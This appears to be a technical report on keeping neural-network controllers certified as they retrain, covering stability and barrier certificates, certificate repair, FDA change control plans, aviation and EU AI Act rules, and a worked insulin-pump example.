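A Lyapunov function proves stability for every state in a region. It assigns each state a number, somewhat like energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the controller makes this number fall at every step, the plant must approach the target.

For the one-variable plant, x² can serve as the measure of distance from the target. It shrinks by 2 per cent a step under the stable controller and grows by 2.2 per cent a step under the unstable one. A single step exposes the fault that comparing the controllers' actions missed, because this check measures whether the plant is getting closer to its target.

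Any change in the weights can break a controller's stability proof, so engineers have to repeat the proof after each update. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes a "certification gate", which fixes the weights after training and searches for a new certificate before accepting the controller. The result does not depend on how training found the weights. If the search fails, the gate rejects the controller, although it may still be stable and another kind of certificate might exist. Training can then resume with a penalty for violating the certificate's conditions.

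*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) builds the check into a steering network's training. If an update breaks the certificate, the training procedure moves the weights back to values that satisfy it.

### Re-verifying a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate proves that the plant never enters an unsafe state. It assigns each state a number that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every permitted starting state. The controller must never let the number become positive.

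Suppose the tank overflows above 2.3 m, and let the number be B = h − 2.3, where h is the level. One common condition is

B at the next step ≤ 0.9 · B now

At 2.1 m the remaining gap is 20 cm, and the condition requires at least 18 cm to remain one step later. The water can rise by at most a tenth of the remaining gap in each step, so it cannot reach the rim. This certificate covers the neural controller's own actions, whereas a recoverable region depends on what the backup can do.

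Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair such a certificate when a new, lasting obstacle appears (*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*). They draw a box around the obstacle and leave the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first adjust only the last layer of the certificate network. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both for that box alone. Finally, they check the crossings between the box and its surroundings.

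The method handled five new obstacles in each of four small simulated tasks. Full retraining usually failed to produce a certified controller within two hours. In the only three cases where retraining succeeded, local repair was 3.5 to 26 times as fast, with an average of 17.3. The repaired controllers earned 16.2 per cent less reward than the original. The method also needs an accurate plant model, and the grid of states it checks grows very quickly as a plant gains variables.

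Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, ask how much of an old guarantee survives when the plant changes in a known area and the controller stays the same. Their certificates give a probability of reaching a target safely. The certificate's value is at most 1 at the start, and the chance of ever reaching a state with value c is at most 1/c. Engineers can therefore assume the worst about the changed area and still calculate

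new guarantee = min(old guarantee, 1 − 1/c)

where c is the lowest value in that area. In one example, a warehouse robot had at least an 88 per cent chance of crossing safely between two rooms. After an unknown change in a third room, the guarantee fell to 70 per cent. The calculation took about a thousandth of the time of a complete new certification. It cannot help much with a worn motor, which changes the robot's response everywhere.

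All these proofs depend on a plant model. If the one-variable plant has drifted so that its uncontrolled deviation grows by 25 per cent a step instead of 20, the controller −0.210x no longer keeps it stable, but a check that uses the old model will still pass the controller.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, address plants with no known model. Their monitor watches successive states and raises a warning when the certificate's value changes in a way it should not. The warning can come well before the plant reaches an unsafe state. The states that caused the warnings become training data for both the controller and the certificate, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. The method improved safety in two simulated control tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot guarantee correctness in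 states the monitor has never seen.

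## What regulators require when a learned controller changes

A regulator approves a medical device or an aircraft system based on evidence about one version of it. Retraining a neural controller changes its weights, so that evidence no longer describes the controller in use. Requiring a new approval after every update would keep the evidence current, but it would leave the patient or plant with an outdated controller during the wait. US medical-device law and the EU's AI Act let the manufacturer describe future changes in advance, so that the original approval covers them. Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on networks whose weights stay fixed after training.

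### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects in one. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. The current issue, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

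- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its effect on performance.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The 2024 text recommends a few specific changes, each tied to a test. A plan to "improve the controller as data arrive" would be too vague. The changes must also not alter the device's intended use.

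In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software that comes close to being a controller recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician enters into the machine. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software for a patient group for which it previously had too little data. If the new version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. But if the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the answers that count as correct) from the one in the plan, it needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining.

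An unexpected improvement can also fall outside a plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains a hospital monitor and finds that it can now predict when a patient will become unstable. The plan covered only detecting instability, so the manufacturer must go back to the FDA before adding the new claim.

Some of the FDA's recommendations address retraining problems that could go unnoticed. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, to guard against small performance losses that add up over many updates. It should keep test data away from the developers and explain how it will stop them from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. The FDA also asks what would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

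The manufacturer must commit that, if a version fails its tests, it will record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable when a test rig has broken, but a manufacturer that used it freely could retest until a bad version passed by luck. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

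Other countries may also adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators can do so. The US rules are also still developing. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

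### Whether automatic updates can qualify

A plan can include updates that software makes without human review, but the FDA promises only to "consider" them. It notes that such updates add complexity, suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change, and advises discussing them with the agency before applying. The plan should state whether each change is automatic or manual. The 2024 text allows updates at intervals ranging from a year or more to continuous adaptation, and lists data drift as one possible trigger for retraining. However, none of its six worked examples includes a device that retrains itself.

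The plan must also specify whether an update will go to every device or only to one hospital or patient, which greatly affects testing. For evidence from real use that an insulin controller causes dangerously low glucose on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 days without such an event. A thousand patients who share one version can supply those days in a month, but a single patient with a personal version would need 82 years. A manufacturer whose controller retrains separately for each patient therefore has to rely on simulation and on limits to what retraining may change.

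### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance treats two kinds of AI as separate problems: "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning makes a similar distinction, covering models that engineers train and then freeze for approval but excluding models that learn during operation.

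An airline could still collect data in flight for the manufacturer to use in retraining on the ground. The authorities could then assess the new frozen version as a design change. Learning in flight is much harder to fit into this system. The network on NASA's F-15 adjusted its weights 80 times a second, too often for anyone to approve each version. Approval of such a controller would have to cover the learning method and the limits placed on it. NASA's flights were experiments with test pilots, so they are not a precedent for certifying one in an airliner.

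### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law but covers medical devices. It classifies AI as high-risk if the AI is part of a product, such as an insulin controller, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. That documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements as it changes. The FDA's predetermined change control plans follow the same principle, but the Act has nothing like the FDA's long list of questions about data, retraining and tests.

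Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. In a controller, every output influences later inputs by design, so the practical task is to keep bad actions from corrupting the training data. If an insulin controller always gives small doses, for example, its records contain no evidence of what a larger dose would do. Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

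Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties did not yet apply to an insulin controller in December 2026.

### An insulin controller that retrains after an alarm

Suppose a controller calculates a correcting dose of insulin from the patient's glucose reading:

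dose = (glucose − target) / f

where f is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin should produce. The approved value is 2 millimoles per litre. After several days in which glucose has fallen by only 60 per cent of the predicted amount, a monitor raises an alarm, and the software retrains. The new data imply that f is 1.2.

The patient may have become less sensitive to insulin. Or the sensor may have been understating changes in glucose, in which case the patient's true sensitivity is still 2. The table shows the result of one dose at a true glucose level of 12, with a target of 6, after the patient has put in a new, accurate sensor. It ignores food and earlier doses.

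| Value of f in use | Dose (units) | Glucose afterward if the patient changed | Glucose afterward if the old sensor was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (frozen) | 3.00 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.6 (change limited to 20%) | 3.75 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 (no limit) | 5.00 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Unlimited retraining gives the ideal result if the patient has changed, but a dangerous overdose if the sensor was at fault. Limiting the change in f to 20 per cent keeps glucose above 4 if the sensor was at fault, but corrects less than half of the error if the patient has changed. A plan could therefore allow the software to change only f, and by no more than 20 per cent. The limit has to be measured from the approved value, because if it were measured from the previous version, three updates could bring f down to 1.02. For a neural controller, the plan would have to limit the doses themselves, because a small change in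 the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

In the United States, the FDA would check the plan before the device went on sale. The manufacturer would then check each update, or the software would if the plan allowed automatic release. The FDA does not intend to review those updates, even if the manufacturer later applies for a different change, but it would want a summary of them. Much therefore depends on the plan's acceptance test. In the simulated artificial pancreas described earlier, only low glucose counted as unsafe, so a version that left glucose far too high could pass a test copied from it. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will confirm that alarms still work after an update and whether it has criteria for restoring the previous version. Under the EU Act, an independent assessor would examine the planned changes as part of the first assessment, and the provider would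 then have to monitor the device in use.

A US manufacturer must document each change and the analysis behind it, including any failed tests. The 2024 guidance cites a duty to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after its release. The FDA also recommends that the labelling describe the plan, the changes made so far and the device's current performance for users. The EU Act requires the system to log events automatically. Providers must keep those logs for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years.

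A useful entry for one retraining would include the alarm, the readings used, the sensor's serial number, the old and new values of f, the test results and the time of the switch. If a batch of sensors later proved faulty, the manufacturer could find every pump that was retrained on their readings.

### Frozen versions or continual learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed controller should keep learning if it is too limited to find the best behaviour in advance but still receives a score for its actions. They consider the objection that engineers can test a fixed controller exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish its performance limits before release. They reply that the world keeps changing, so a fixed controller will either become unsafe or need human intervention, which has its own risks.

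The main argument for freezing a controller is that its test results continue to describe the version in use. The argument cannot rely on exhaustive tests, because no test programme can cover every state of a patient or an aircraft. A frozen model also gives the monitor a fixed standard, whereas a model that keeps learning can adapt to a sensor fault so that the alarm stops. But the tests were run under particular conditions. Once the patient in the example has changed, the frozen controller's dose leaves glucose at 8.4 instead of 6, however thoroughly the manufacturer tested it.

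Behdin and colleagues demonstrate such a decline with a simulated motor that has to swing a hinged rod upright while rust builds up in the hinge. Friction reduces the rod's speed at each step by

b × speed × length of the step

where b grows roughly with the square of time. One controller learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied it and ran the copy without further learning. When there was no rust, the copies eventually did as well as the learner. With rust they fell behind, because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff hinge requires. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

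The experiment supports the claim that fixed controllers can degrade, but it is weak evidence that learning in service is safe. The learner was not a neural network, it received an accurate score at every step, and the only consequence of failing to raise the rod was a lower score. Learning also does not always repair the decline. For Hammond and colleagues' simulated diabetic patient, fine-tuning was slightly worse than no update.

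The commercial successes that Behdin and colleagues describe come from settings where mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers can release a version and collect data for the next within about two hours. With online learning, the system made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28 per cent. A programmer can discard a bad suggestion after receiving it, which a patient can't do with a dose of insulin. The ride-hailing company Lyft earned over $30 million a year in extra revenue from a system that learns as it matches drivers with riders. Even for this system, engineers ran extensive trials, alternating between matching policies, before releasing it worldwide.

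Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the score can be trusted, and acknowledge that a deteriorating sensor can corrupt what the system learns. This is a large exception for physical controllers. In the insulin example, the score depends on the glucose reading, which may itself be faulty, so the controller would first need independent evidence, such as a finger-prick blood test. A backup controller can often keep the plant safe while someone investigates, so the options are not limited to unsafe decline and risky human intervention. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend keeping fallback policies ready. A fallback gives the most protection if it has not learned from the same suspect data.

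A pump that retrained automatically within the limits of an authorised plan could partly satisfy both sides, because *Position* counts retraining as continual learning if the system starts it by itself. The two sides would still disagree about who decides when and how the pump learns. Behdin and colleagues want the system to decide, and they recommend treating saved copies of the model as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". The FDA expects identifiable versions, tests with fixed pass marks and a comparison with the original.

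Limits set in advance also cover only changes someone foresaw. If the patient's sensitivity really has fallen by 40 per cent, a pump with a 20 per cent limit cannot adapt fully, and it should alert a clinician when it reaches the limit. The manufacturer could use records of such cases to argue for a wider limit, but the FDA expects that changing the plan will generally require a new submission.
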